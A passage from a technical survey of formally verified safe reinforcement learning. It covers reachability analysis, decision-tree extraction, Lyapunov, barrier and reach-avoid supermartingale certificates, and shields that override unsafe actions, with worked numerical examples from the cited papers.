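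Developers can also start from a policy that already works. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) combines a safety loss built from verified bounds with a penalty for departing from the actions of a pre-trained controller. This is close to repair, though the new controller may still act differently from the original wherever the safety loss outweighs the penalty.

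*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) extends the approach to larger systems and to motion in continuous time. Its tool, DiffReach, represents a reachable set mainly as a linear function of the starting state, plus a range for the error. Like the zonotopes in VESPA, this representation tracks the relationships between variables, so the cart example would produce no false alarm for training to remove.

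DiffReach runs many of these calculations in parallel on a graphics processor and provides gradients for training. Shen and Chou add a penalty for large reachable sets to the usual training loss and gradually increase both the horizon and the size of the disturbances. They tested the system on quadrotors and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped object, including on hardware, and ran evaluations with up to 72 dimensions. Their main representation grows with the square of the number of dimensions, while a full quadratic one grows with the cube, so at 72 dimensions it needs about 5,000 coefficients instead of about 370,000.

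Shen and Chou train both the dynamics model and the controller to have small reachable sets. This makes planning with the model easier to verify, but the sets could also be small because the model understates how much disturbances grow in the real system. The prediction loss discourages this, but the proof is still only as reliable as the model's fit to the real system.

### Trees and small programs

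A developer can also choose a type of policy that is easier to verify from the start. Decision trees are a common choice because a verifier can analyse each leaf's region separately, as the VESPA loop does, without bounding a neural network. However, trees are difficult to train by reinforcement learning because their hard thresholds don't provide useful gradients.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, train a neural network first and then extract a decision tree from it. Their algorithm, VIPER, runs the network, records its action in each state, and trains a tree to copy those actions. It then lets the tree control the agent, labels the states the tree visits with the actions the network would have taken there, and adds them to the training data for the next tree. The added states matter because a tree that makes small mistakes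 soon reaches states that the network's own runs never included.

VIPER also concentrates on decisions with serious consequences. It samples each state in proportion to

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the network's expected return from s and the minimum is the return after the worst action. On the wet patch, hurrying is worth 5 and walking slowly 4.5, so the weight is 0.5. A state where the wrong action forfeits a return of 10 would have a weight of 10 and appear 20 times as often in the training data. The tree can then use its limited number of branches where mistakes cost the most.

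On a version of Atari Pong that gives the agent positions and speeds instead of images, VIPER extracted a tree with 769 nodes that won every point. A standard imitation method, which treats all mistakes as equally bad, needed 7,967 nodes for the same result. Bastani and colleagues then measured how much they could disturb a state before the tree changed its action, which took less than 3 seconds per state. For the same measurement on a neural network, the verifier Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

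But extraction can introduce new failures. In a simplified Pong game, both the network and the 31-node tree extracted from it scored perfectly in tests. A constraint solver then found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree could move the paddle back and forth and miss the ball. The original network didn't have this failure, although it may have had others that no one could check for. After looking at the counterexample, Bastani and colleagues added one node at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in that situation, and the solver proved that the corrected tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked, but that changes the game instead of the policy.

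Their cart-pole proof is much weaker. A 3-node tree earned a perfect reward, but the solver proved only that the pole would stay up for 10 steps under a linear approximation of the dynamics.

Trees may perform somewhat worse than networks on harder tasks. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree earned a reward of 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189. It needed 9,757 nodes to come that close, and Bastani and colleagues don't report a safety proof for it. A smaller tree would be easier to verify but would probably copy the network less well.

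## Learning a policy together with a proof of its safety

Because reachable sets loosen with every step, Wu and colleagues could prove their drones safe for at most a second of flight. A certificate avoids this problem by assigning a number to every state, so the proof only has to compare the number at each state with the number one step later. If the numbers satisfy the required condition at every state, the proof covers trajectories of any length.

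Finding the certificate is the hard part. Control engineers usually design one by hand, often starting from the energy of the physical system (Abate, 2025, *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*). More recently, researchers have trained neural networks as certificates, often together with the policy they certify.

### From trajectories to single states

A *Lyapunov function* proves that a system settles at a chosen resting point. Its value is zero at that point, positive everywhere else, and lower after each step. Abate compares it to stored energy, which the system loses until it comes to rest. The cart from the earlier examples moves left by half its position at each step, from x to x/2. It has the Lyapunov function V(x) = x², which falls to a quarter of its value at each step, so the cart approaches 0 from any starting position.

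A *barrier function* proves that a system never enters an unsafe region. Its value is at or below a threshold at every starting state and above it at every unsafe state, and no step can raise it past the threshold. The cart starts between 0 and 1, and the drop lies beyond −0.3, so B(x) = −x works with a threshold of 0. B is at most 0 at every start and above 0.3 past the drop. Each step halves x, so if x is not negative before a step, it is not negative afterward, and B stays at most 0. By induction, the cart never reaches the drop.

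A system with a Lyapunov function may still pass through an unsafe region on its way to rest, and a system with a barrier function may never get anywhere. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, use a certificate that covers both requirements. It has two levels, β and a higher level α, and must satisfy three conditions:

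- V(x) ≤ β at every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state.
- At every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ β, one step lowers V by at least ε.

V starts at or below β and only falls, so it can't reach α. If V has a lowest possible value, it can't keep falling by ε forever, so the system eventually enters the goal. For example, if β is 1, the lowest value is −10 and ε is 0.1, the system reaches the goal within 110 steps.

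### Reach-avoid supermartingales

With random disturbances, no useful function falls at every step, because a gust of wind can always push the system the wrong way. But V can still fall on average. A random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value is called a supermartingale. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, use this idea to define the *reach-avoid supermartingale*, or RASM. It proves that the system reaches a target without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p. The conditions are:

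1. V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
2. V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state.
3. V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
4. At every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the average of V one step later is at most V(x) − ε, for some fixed ε above 0.

If p is 0.9, V must be at least 10 on unsafe states. Suppose the system had a 20% chance of reaching an unsafe state, and we stopped each run once V reached 10. At least a fifth of runs would stop this way, and V is never negative in the others, so its average would be at least 0.2 × 10 = 2. This is impossible because the average starts at 1 or less and never rises. The same argument rules out any probability above 1/10.

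The fixed decrease ε rules out the system running forever without reaching either the target or an unsafe state. If V starts at 1 and loses at least 0.01 per step on average, the expected time until the system reaches the target or V reaches 10 is at most 100 steps, so one of the two happens with probability 1. The chance that V reaches 10 first is at most 1/10, so the system reaches the target safely with probability at least 9/10. The wet-patch certificate bounded the risk in the same way, on a scale where the unsafe state had the value 1.

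The definition doesn't allow p = 1 when there are unsafe states, because 1/(1 − p) would be infinite. It also places no condition on what the system does after reaching the target, so a robot that reaches its dock and then rolls off the edge still satisfies the specification.

### Training two networks against a verifier

Žikelić and colleagues represent the policy and the certificate as two neural networks and train them in a loop:

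1. Train the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in unsafe states.
2. Lay a grid over the state space and train the certificate network on its points.
3. Check the RASM conditions. If they hold everywhere, return the policy, the certificate and the proven probability.
4. Otherwise, add the points that violate a condition to the training data, train both networks again, make the grid finer and return to step 3.

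If the loop reaches its time limit, it returns "unknown". Step 1 gives the policy a head start because training two networks that depend on each other is often unstable.

The certificate network's output layer can't produce negative numbers, so the first RASM condition always holds. Each of the others has its own term in the loss:

```
L_start    = largest value of  max( V(x) − 1, 0 )            over stored starting states
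L_unsafe   = largest value of  max( 1/(1 − p) − V(x), 0 )    over stored unsafe states
L_decrease = average value of  max( A(x) − V(x) + τK, 0 )    over stored states outside the target

loss = L_start + L_unsafe + L_decrease + c · (penalty for steep networks)
```

A(x) is the average of V over a sample of possible next states, and τK is a safety margin that the grid check requires. L_start and L_unsafe are zero when their conditions hold at all the stored states. L_decrease is stricter, and is zero only if A(x) is below V(x) by at least τK at every stored state outside the target.

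A loss of zero does not prove the policy safe, because the loss is computed only on stored states and sampled disturbances. The verifier has to cover all the states and disturbances in between. For the starting and unsafe states, it computes bounds on V over each whole grid cell. To bound the average of V one step later, it divides the range of disturbances into small pieces, multiplies an upper bound on V for each piece by that piece's probability, and adds the results. The sum is never below the true average.

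### Why a finite grid covers a continuous space

The fourth condition has to hold at infinitely many states, but the verifier checks it only at grid points. This is enough if the functions involved can't change too quickly between the points. If two inputs to a function differ by d, its outputs differ by at most L · d, where L is the function's *Lipschitz constant*. Let L_V, L_π and L_f be the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the policy and the system's dynamics.

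Take any state x and a grid point g within distance τ of it. Then:

- V(x) and V(g) differ by at most L_V · τ.
- The policy's actions at x and g differ by at most L_π · τ.
- Under the same disturbance, the next states differ by at most L_f · (1 + L_π) · τ.
- V at those next states therefore differs by at most L_V · L_f · (1 + L_π) · τ, and so does its average.

In the worst case, moving from g to x lowers V by the amount in the first line and raises the average one step later by the amount in the last. Together these come to τK, where

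K = L_V · (L_f · (1 + L_π) + 1)

If the average value of V one step after the grid point g is below V(g) by more than τK, then the average one step after x is also below V(x). Because there are finitely many grid points, the smallest amount by which the decrease exceeds τK at any of them is positive, and it serves as ε for the whole space.

For example, if L_V = 2, L_f = 1 and L_π = 0.5, then K = 5, and a grid with τ = 0.01 has a margin of 0.05. Suppose V is 1 at some grid point and averages 0.97 one step later. The decrease of 0.03 is smaller than the margin, so the check fails. Halving τ reduces the margin to 0.025, and the check passes without any change to the networks.

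If V averages 1.02 one step later, no grid will help, because the certificate rises at that point and at least one network has to change. To reduce the loss, training can raise V at the current state or lower it at the next states, which changes only the certificate. It can also change the policy's action so that the system moves to states where V is already lower. A counterexample therefore refutes the pair of networks, not necessarily the policy, and training may change a good action because the certificate is poor. Žikelić and colleagues also add a loss term that encourages the certificate to have its lowest point inside the target, because they found that this sometimes stops the policy from drifting away from its task.

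The penalty for steep networks keeps L_V and L_π small, so a coarser grid is enough. Like the penalty on the volume of reachable boxes, it makes the policy easier to verify but may reduce performance if the task requires sharp changes of action.

### Proven probabilities on three small tasks

Žikelić and colleagues tested the loop on a simple linear system, an inverted pendulum and a collision-avoidance task with two obstacles. All three have two-dimensional states and random disturbances, and each run was limited to three hours. For comparison, they also learned certificates that prove only that the system reaches the target, and worked out what these implied about safety.

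In a further experiment, they initially trained the policies for only 20 rounds instead of 100, then tried to certify them, first with the policy fixed and then with both networks trainable. The table gives the highest probability proved in each case.

| Task | Safety worked out afterwards | RASM | Brief training, policy fixed | Brief training, policy trainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% | none | 96.7% |
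| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | none | none |
| Collision avoidance | none | 90.4% | none | 80.9% |

The comparison shows why safety has to be part of the certificate's training. A bound of 47.9% means that the pendulum's reach-only certificate was only about 1.9 times as high on the unsafe states as at the start, and nothing in its training had pushed it higher there.

These tasks are easier than they sound. The pendulum starts within 0.3 radians of upright and only has to get within 0.2. The linear system starts at most 0.05 from the edge of its target and at least 1.15 from the nearest unsafe state, and its disturbances are tiny. A reasonable policy should almost never fail on these tasks, so the missing 6.7% is probably due more to the certificate than to the policy.

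The last two columns show that the loop can sometimes repair a policy. When it could train the policy, the loop needed four rounds on the linear system and three on collision avoidance. On the pendulum it ran out of time after seven rounds, and Žikelić and colleagues conclude that the loop needs a decent starting policy. The search found no certificate for the briefly trained policies, but this doesn't establish that they are unsafe, as Žikelić and colleagues describe them.

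### High probabilities need steep certificates

A failure rate of one in ten is far too high for most safety-critical systems, but a lower rate requires a steeper certificate. V has to climb from at most 1 at the start to at least 1/(1 − p) at the unsafe states. If the starting and unsafe states are a distance of 1 apart, the Lipschitz constant L_V is at least 9 for p = 0.9 and at least 999,999 for p = 0.999999. The margin τK grows in proportion, so the grid has to be finer.

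Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent the *logarithm* of a RASM instead. The logarithm has to be at most 0 at the start and at least log(1/(1 − p)) on unsafe states, which is only 13.8 for p = 0.999999. The decrease condition becomes

log( average of exp(V) one step later ) ≤ V(x) − ε

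This condition is somewhat harder to satisfy than a fall in the average of V itself, because the exponential gives extra weight to rare jumps towards danger, but it makes the grid check much easier. Badings and colleagues give an example with p = 0.9999 and a state where the logarithm is 5, so the original certificate is about 148. On a certain grid, checking the original certificate directly would require its average one step later to be below −52, which is impossible for a positive function. The logarithmic check on the same grid requires that average to be below 146. To match this, the direct check would need a grid more than 60 times finer in each dimension, or more than 3,600 times as many points in two dimensions.

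Badings and colleagues also compute tighter Lipschitz bounds. The standard method multiplies the largest possible effects of each layer, even when those effects belong to different neurons. In one small network, an input can change the first layer's outputs by 5 in total, and the largest second-layer weight is 2, so the standard bound is 10. But 4 of those 5 units go through a neuron whose second-layer weight is only 1. Multiplying each neuron's change by its own weight gives 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6. Also using the shape of the activation function lowers the bound to 4.

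The researchers tested each improvement separately on the three earlier tasks and a harder layout of the linear system. For each version, the table gives the highest probability it could prove in at least eight of ten runs, with a 30-minute limit.

| Task | Neither | Tighter Lipschitz bounds | Logarithm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
| Linear system, harder layout | none | none | 99% | 99.9999% |
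| Inverted pendulum | 80% | 90% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
| Collision avoidance | 80% | 99% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |

The logarithm accounts for most of the gain, but the harder layout needs both. With both, proofs took less than three minutes on average. The first column comes from Badings and colleagues' own version of the older method. They gave it a sixth of the time that Žikelić and colleagues allowed, which may be why it reached only 80% on the pendulum, compared with 92.1% for the original.

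The loop also worked with policies from four other learning algorithms, none of which had a penalty for steep networks, but no single choice of settings worked for all of them. For example, the loop failed with one choice on collision-avoidance policies that two of the algorithms had trained for a million steps, but certified the same policies in under five minutes with another, so the failures evidently came from the search. Policies trained for longer on reward tended to take slightly longer to verify.

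### What a finer grid costs

Abate presents certificates as a way to avoid the state explosion caused by replacing a continuous system with a finite model, but checking them on a grid brings back much of that explosion. At 1,000 points per axis, a two-dimensional space needs a million points and a four-dimensional space needs a trillion.

Badings and colleagues reduce the computation by refining the grid only where necessary. At each point that fails, their verifier checks whether the certificate violates the condition itself or only misses the margin. If every failure only misses the margin, the verifier splits just the cells that failed, and splits them more finely the further they missed. The loop returns to the learner only if the verifier finds a violation of the condition itself. The original loop retrained both networks and refined the grid after every failed round.

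The effect of dimension is still clear in their results. On one three-dimensional task, they proved 99.9999% in under eight minutes on average. On another, a robot task, they proved 99.99% but failed at 99.9999%. On a four-dimensional task with a 90-minute limit, they proved 99.99% in only five of ten runs.

### Docking a spacecraft

Mandal and colleagues avoid the grid by using Marabou, a sound and complete verifier for neural networks. It needs no Lipschitz margin, so every counterexample it returns is a state where the certificate actually violates a condition. However, completeness limits the method to small networks and to dynamics and specifications in a form that Marabou can handle.

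Their task is to dock one spacecraft with another in two dimensions. The state has four variables, two for position and two for velocity. The spacecraft must fly slower as it gets closer to its dock, and the researchers replaced this curved speed limit with a stricter, piecewise-linear one. There are no random disturbances, so the certificate can require V to fall at every step.

Training on reward alone did not reliably produce safe policies here. The researchers trained policies of several sizes by ordinary reinforcement learning and simulated each 4,000 times. Most policies docked nearly every time, but the share of safe runs was 30% with 16 neurons per layer, 5% with 32, 100% with 64 and 92% with 200.

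The researchers then trained a small policy and a certificate together. After each failed check, they added several states near Marabou's counterexample to the training data, so that the networks would not just memorise one point. They gave each attempt 12 hours. With the three conditions unchanged, only one attempt in 25 succeeded, on the smallest starting area. They then fixed V at a low value throughout the goal and a high value throughout the unsafe region, so that the network had to learn V only for the states in between. This worked in all five attempts when the spacecraft started in a square 4 metres across, and in two of five when the square was 6 metres across. It failed on larger squares.

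The proof also gives little information about how long docking takes. In the earlier example, an ε of 0.1 guaranteed arrival within 110 steps. With the ε of 10⁻⁷ that Mandal and colleagues used, that limit would rise to 110 million steps. In simulation, most of the policies docked in 50 to 60 steps.

### Joining several certificates

Mandal and colleagues train a chain of policies to cover larger areas. The first docks from a small square around the goal. The next starts from a larger square and only has to reach a state where the first policy's certificate is at most β, because the first policy is guaranteed to dock from there. Each further policy hands over to the one before it in the same way.

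With five policies, the researchers obtained a proof for a square 22 metres across, about 13 times the area of the largest square they could handle with a single policy. They report a total time of 5.7 hours, but this counts only the fastest of five attempts at each stage, so the actual computing took several times longer. Nearly every attempt in the chain succeeded, which suggests that smaller steps also make training more reliable.

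Switching from one policy to the next doesn't weaken the guarantee of success in a system without randomness. In a random system, however, each policy can fail, and the probabilities of success multiply. If three policies run in sequence and each succeeds with probability 90%, the whole sequence is guaranteed to succeed with probability only 72.9%.

In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) face this problem in a maze of nine rooms, where an agent has to cross from one corner to the opposite one without touching a wall. Their original loop found no certificate for the whole task, and the policy trained by reward alone sometimes hit a wall. They then listed possible trips between rooms and ran the loop on each for up to four hours. Their algorithm, CLAPS, records the highest proven probability of reaching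 each room and skips training for trips out of rooms where that probability is already too low.

CLAPS found a route of three trips with a complete proof. The simplest route, through the corner room beside the bottom wall, had no proof, so a designer dividing the task by hand might well have chosen subtasks that the verifier couldn't prove. But the guarantees are weak. The proven probability is 72.3% for reaching a neighbouring room and 72.2% for going from there to the central room, or only 52.2% for both trips. The true probability is probably much higher, since none of the simulated paths that the paper shows for the final route touches a wall.

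The same paper proves a better bound for any RASM. An agent that moves a limited distance per step needs at least N steps to reach an unsafe state, and V falls on average during those steps. If the expected value of V after each step is at most γ times its current value, the chance of failure is at most (1 − p) · γᴺ instead of 1 − p. With γ = 0.99 and N = 20, this raises a 90% lower bound on the probability of staying safe to 91.8%.

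The paper gives an example in which a bound of 99% becomes 99.87%, but the numbers don't fit the maze. The example assumes that V has a Lipschitz constant of 5 and rises from 1 to 100, which takes a distance of at least 19.8. No two points in the maze are more than 6 apart. At the paper's step size of 0.1, the agent can cross that distance in 60 steps, so with γ = 0.99 the new bound can cut the failure probability by at most 45%.

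### Certificates from value functions

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a second network, the value function, which estimates the expected future reward from each state. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under a suitable reward, this function can be turned into a certificate.

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step once it is in a goal that it never leaves, and 0 before that. With a discount factor γ = 0.9, the value in the goal is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. One step away it is 9, two steps away 8.1, and three steps away 7.29. Subtract each value from 10 and the result is a function that falls as the agent approaches:

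| Steps from the goal | Value | Certificate (10 − value) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.29 | 2.71 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 |

More generally, the theorem covers requirements of the form "if the agent keeps returning to A, it also keeps returning to B", including in continuous state spaces. Every LTL formula can be translated into a set of these requirements by adding an automaton that tracks progress. One version of the reward requires the designer to know which states the agent will never leave. Another requires only the specification and a bound on how often the agent visits A before it next reaches B. This second version rewards visits to B, penalises visits to A outside B, and applies no discount elsewhere.

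Abate and colleagues tested eight specifications on a slippery 20 × 20 grid, each with one policy that always satisfied it and one that didn't. The certificates passed the check for all eight good policies and failed it for all eight bad ones, and PRISM independently confirmed which policies always satisfied their specifications. The researchers computed the value functions exactly by solving linear equations and left learned value functions to future work.

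That step could be difficult. In the example, the certificate falls by 0.81 between three steps from the goal and two, but 100 steps away it falls by only 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.00003. For the check to succeed, the error in a neural network's estimate would need to be smaller than that. A discount factor closer to 1 makes the decrease larger, but it usually makes values harder to learn. The method can also prove only requirements that hold with probability 1, so it can't yet certify a bound such as 95%.

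### Certificates from language models

The verifier checks every candidate from scratch, so a candidate can come from any source. A language model can therefore replace the learner by reading the system's equations and proposing a formula for V.

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once, can then search for a state that violates a condition. Any state it finds goes back to the model as feedback. Alternatively, the model can write a proof for the proof assistant Lean to check. For the cart, the model might propose B(x) = −x, and the main step of the proof is that x/2 is not negative if x is not negative.

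A short formula is easier to check than a network with hundreds of neurons, but it may not be flexible enough to certify a complicated neural policy. If the model also translates the task into the solver's language, someone has to check the translation, because a valid proof about the wrong equations doesn't show that the system is safe.

### When the search finds nothing

A failed search, like a failed certificate, doesn't prove that the policy is unsafe. The policy may violate the specification, but the search can also fail because the certificate network is too small, training stopped at a poor solution, or the margin is too wide for the grid. Sometimes a safe policy has no certificate of the required kind. Abate notes that researchers know many sufficient conditions for a proof but have only begun to work out which are also necessary.

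In the spacecraft experiments, finding a proof depended heavily on the search. Five attempts on the 6-metre square used the same method for the same task, but two ended with a proof and three ran out of time.

A developer can simulate the policy to find out whether it is at fault. If a policy that should fail at most 10% of the time fails in 300 of 1,000 runs, it almost certainly violates the specification and needs more training. If it never fails, the certificate is more likely the problem, and using a finer grid, using a larger network or dividing the task into subtasks is a better use of time. Simulation helps less when the allowed failure rate is very low, because the failures that matter are then too rare for most tests to catch.

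The search in this form requires a reliable model. The verifier needs the equations of motion, their Lipschitz constant and the probabilities of the disturbances, and its proof holds only for those. If real gusts are stronger than the modelled ones, V may rise on average where it was proved to fall. Badings and colleagues list robustness to such differences as future work. Abate describes a method that replaces the solver with the samples used in training, so it needs no equations. It gives a weaker, statistical guarantee that depends on how well the samples represent the system.

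## Overriding unsafe actions while the agent learns

A search for a certificate can run for hours, and the agent can crash in the meantime. A shield prevents such crashes by checking each action before the agent carries it out.

### Computing a shield as a game

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the shield before learning begins, from a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. They treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses the agent's actions and the other chooses how the environment responds. The first player loses if the specification is ever violated. The algorithm finds the states from which this player can always avoid losing:

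1. Start with all the states that do not violate the specification.
2. Remove every state in which each action has at least one possible outcome outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing more to remove.

The states that remain form the *winning region*. In each of them, the shield allows exactly those actions whose possible outcomes all lie in the region. Every state in the region has at least one such action, and the shield blocks an action only if the environment could force a violation after it.

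Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out and, if the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in. After each switch, the valve must stay in its new position for at least three seconds. If the agent opens the valve at a level of 94, the tank could gain 6 litres and overflow before the valve can close again. The shield therefore blocks opening above 93. Below 4 litres, it keeps the valve open, because closing it for three seconds could empty the tank. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

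The calculation uses only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. The wet floor from the earlier examples therefore cannot have such a shield, because the agent can slip directly from the start into the unsafe state, which puts the start outside the winning region. A task like this needs a shield that tolerates some risk.

### Filtering choices or replacing them

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. This is equivalent to learning in a smaller decision process without the unsafe actions. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. It also works on a policy that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield. In one version, the agent ranks several actions and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one.

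With either design, the environment and the shield together form an ordinary decision process, so a learning algorithm that converges in such a process still converges with the shield in place. The shield has to choose replacement actions by a fixed rule, and the learner may need the shield's state as input. In the water tank, for example, that input must include how long ago the valve last switched.

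### What to tell the learner after an override

When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the learner can update its estimate for the replacement as usual, since that is the action it took. How to treat the proposed action is less obvious. Alshiekh and colleagues consider giving it a penalty or the same reward as the replacement.

Suppose a shield on the wet patch always replaces hurrying with walking slowly, which has an expected return of 4.5. The table shows the value the learner ends up assigning to hurrying.

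| Update for the blocked action | Learned value of hurrying | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|
| None | its starting value | depends on the starting value |
| Replacement's reward | 4.5 | tie |
| Penalty of −1 | −1 | walking slowly |
| Replacement's reward minus 1 | 3.5 | walking slowly |

If the agent credits the unsafe action with the reward its replacement earned, it has no reason to avoid that action. This is harmless while the shield is active, and the agent can concentrate on its task. Penalizing the unsafe action instead teaches the agent to avoid it without experiencing an accident, but only in states where the shield has stepped in. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore say that the shield must stay on after training in both cases.

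The experiments don't settle whether agents learn better with or without a penalty for unsafe actions. In a 15 × 9 grid world with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the best path. In a 9 × 9 grid with bombs, an agent that ranked three actions and received penalties reached the maximum reward. Shielded agents learned faster than unshielded ones in the grids, a driving task and the water tank. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without changing the score.

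### A verified program that guards a network

A finite game is hard to set up for a system with continuous states and actions. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, instead build a shield from an already trained neural network policy. They search for a simple program that imitates the network, prove the program safe, and use it to guard the network.

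The program is usually a linear rule, such as a = θ₁x + θ₂y. A random search adjusts θ to bring the program's actions close to the network's, with a large penalty for reaching unsafe states. The verifier then looks for an *invariant*, a set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the system never leaves under the program's control. It describes the set as the states where E(s) ≤ 0, where E is a polynomial that works like the barrier functions described earlier.

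One linear rule may not be safe from every start, so the algorithm adds rules until their invariants cover all the starting states:

1. Pick a starting state that no invariant covers yet. This is the counterexample.
2. Fit a program to the network for a region of starts around that state.
3. Look for an invariant that covers the region. If there is none, halve the region's radius and return to step 2.
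4. Otherwise, store the program with its invariant and return to step 1.

A counterexample here is only a starting state from which the network has not been proved safe, and the network may still be safe from it. The radius can also keep shrinking forever, so the loop may never end.

### The two-branch oscillator

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the loop with the Duffing oscillator, whose position x and velocity y change according to

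x′ = y

y′ = −0.6y − x − x³ + a

The starting states have x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. A state is unsafe if either variable is above 5 or below −5. The algorithm first picks the start (−0.46, −0.36) and finds the rule a = 0.39x − 1.41y, with the invariant

E₁ = 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + 1.4x²y² + 0.4xy³ + 29.6x³ + 20.1x²y + 11.3xy² + 1.6y³ + 25.2x² + 39.2xy + 53.7y² − 680 ≤ 0

This does not cover the start (2.249, 2), which becomes the next counterexample. From there the algorithm finds a second rule, a = 0.88x − 2.34y, with the invariant

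E₂ = 12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² − 5.9x³ − 1.5xy² − 0.3y³ + 2.2x² + 4.7xy + 40.4y² − 619 ≤ 0

Substituting a few starting states shows why the program needs both branches.

| Start (x, y) | E₁ | E₂ | Rule used |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.46, −0.36) | −665 | −611 | first |
| (2.249, 2) | 1,129 | −164 | second |
| (−2.5, −2) | −1 | 213 | first |

The two invariants together cover every initial state, so the loop ends. The finished program uses the first rule wherever E₁ ≤ 0 and the second wherever only E₂ ≤ 0. At run time, the shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is inside the proven region, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the program's action instead.

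Zhu and colleagues tested 15 control tasks, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. The unshielded networks failed in eight tasks, and the shields prevented all of these failures. The table shows four of those eight tasks. The oscillator in its last row is a different, 18-variable system.

| Task | Failures without shield | Overrides with shield | Extra running time | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
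|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Filtered oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The shielded network settled faster than the program in all 15 tasks, so the network was worth keeping. It also made the program easier to obtain. When the pendulum's control force was limited, direct training failed to produce a safe linear rule, but imitating a network quickly produced one.

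A new shield can also make retraining unnecessary when conditions change. After the pole in cart-pole was lengthened by 0.15 metres, an existing network failed three times in 1,000 runs. Building a shield that prevented these failures took 239 seconds, while training a network of that size took at least 1,500 seconds.

### Improving the shield along with the policy

Zhu and colleagues build their shield after training, so it cannot protect the agent while it learns. A shield built beforehand can, but it may block useful actions throughout training. Anderson and colleagues start with a simple, safe policy written by hand and improve it as the agent's neural network learns. Their method, REVEL, never verifies the network itself. Leading verifiers could not verify any network from the REVEL benchmarks within half an hour.

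The agent follows a combined policy made of a network f, a verified symbolic policy g and g's invariant φ:

```
h(s) = f(s)   if every state that f(s) could lead to is in φ
       g(s)   otherwise
```

Each round has three steps:

1. *Lift.* Train the network to imitate g, and combine the two as above.
2. *Update.* Improve the network by ordinary reinforcement learning. The combined policy stays safe because g and φ do not change.
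3. *Project.* Find a new symbolic policy that imitates the combined policy as closely as possible and is provably safe.

The symbolic policies divide the state space into regions with a linear rule in each. To project, the algorithm cuts a region in two and fits a new rule to each half through a series of adjustments. Before each adjustment, the verifier finds a box of parameter values around the current rule in which every rule is safe. If the adjustment leaves the box, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest point inside. The verifier therefore analyses only a small neighbourhood at a time, but the rule can still move a long way over many adjustments.

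Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL on ten tasks with DDPG, with CPO (an algorithm that limits the expected cost of violations) and with a version of REVEL whose shield never changes. DDPG and CPO each committed violations in eight tasks. In car racing, DDPG averaged 4,956 violations per run, even though its reward included a penalty for them. REVEL's guarantee rules out violations under its worst-case model. REVEL still matched or beat DDPG's performance in seven tasks, and it beat the fixed shield in four, two of them by a wide margin. In an obstacle task, the path under the fixed shield bent sharply where the shield intervened, while REVEL's path was smooth.

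Computing new shields took most of the training time. The paper reports an average of 87%, but this excludes two tasks with simple specifications, where the shares were 5% and 8%. The average over all ten tasks is 71%.

The paper also proves a bound on how much worse REVEL's symbolic policies are, on average over T rounds, than the best one possible. The gap is of order

σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ

Here σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, ε the projection error, β the sampling bias, and L how quickly the gradient of the cost can change. The last term grows with ζ, an upper limit on the probability that the shield acts. When the shield acts, the outcome does not depend on the network's choice, so the network learns nothing useful from it. More training shrinks only the 1/T part. The theorem assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which is rarely true, but the conclusion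 that frequent overrides slow learning is plausible without that assumption.

### Learning the risks during training

REVEL needs a worst-case model from the start. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume only that the designer knows which transitions are possible. They estimate the probabilities from the agent's experience and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes.

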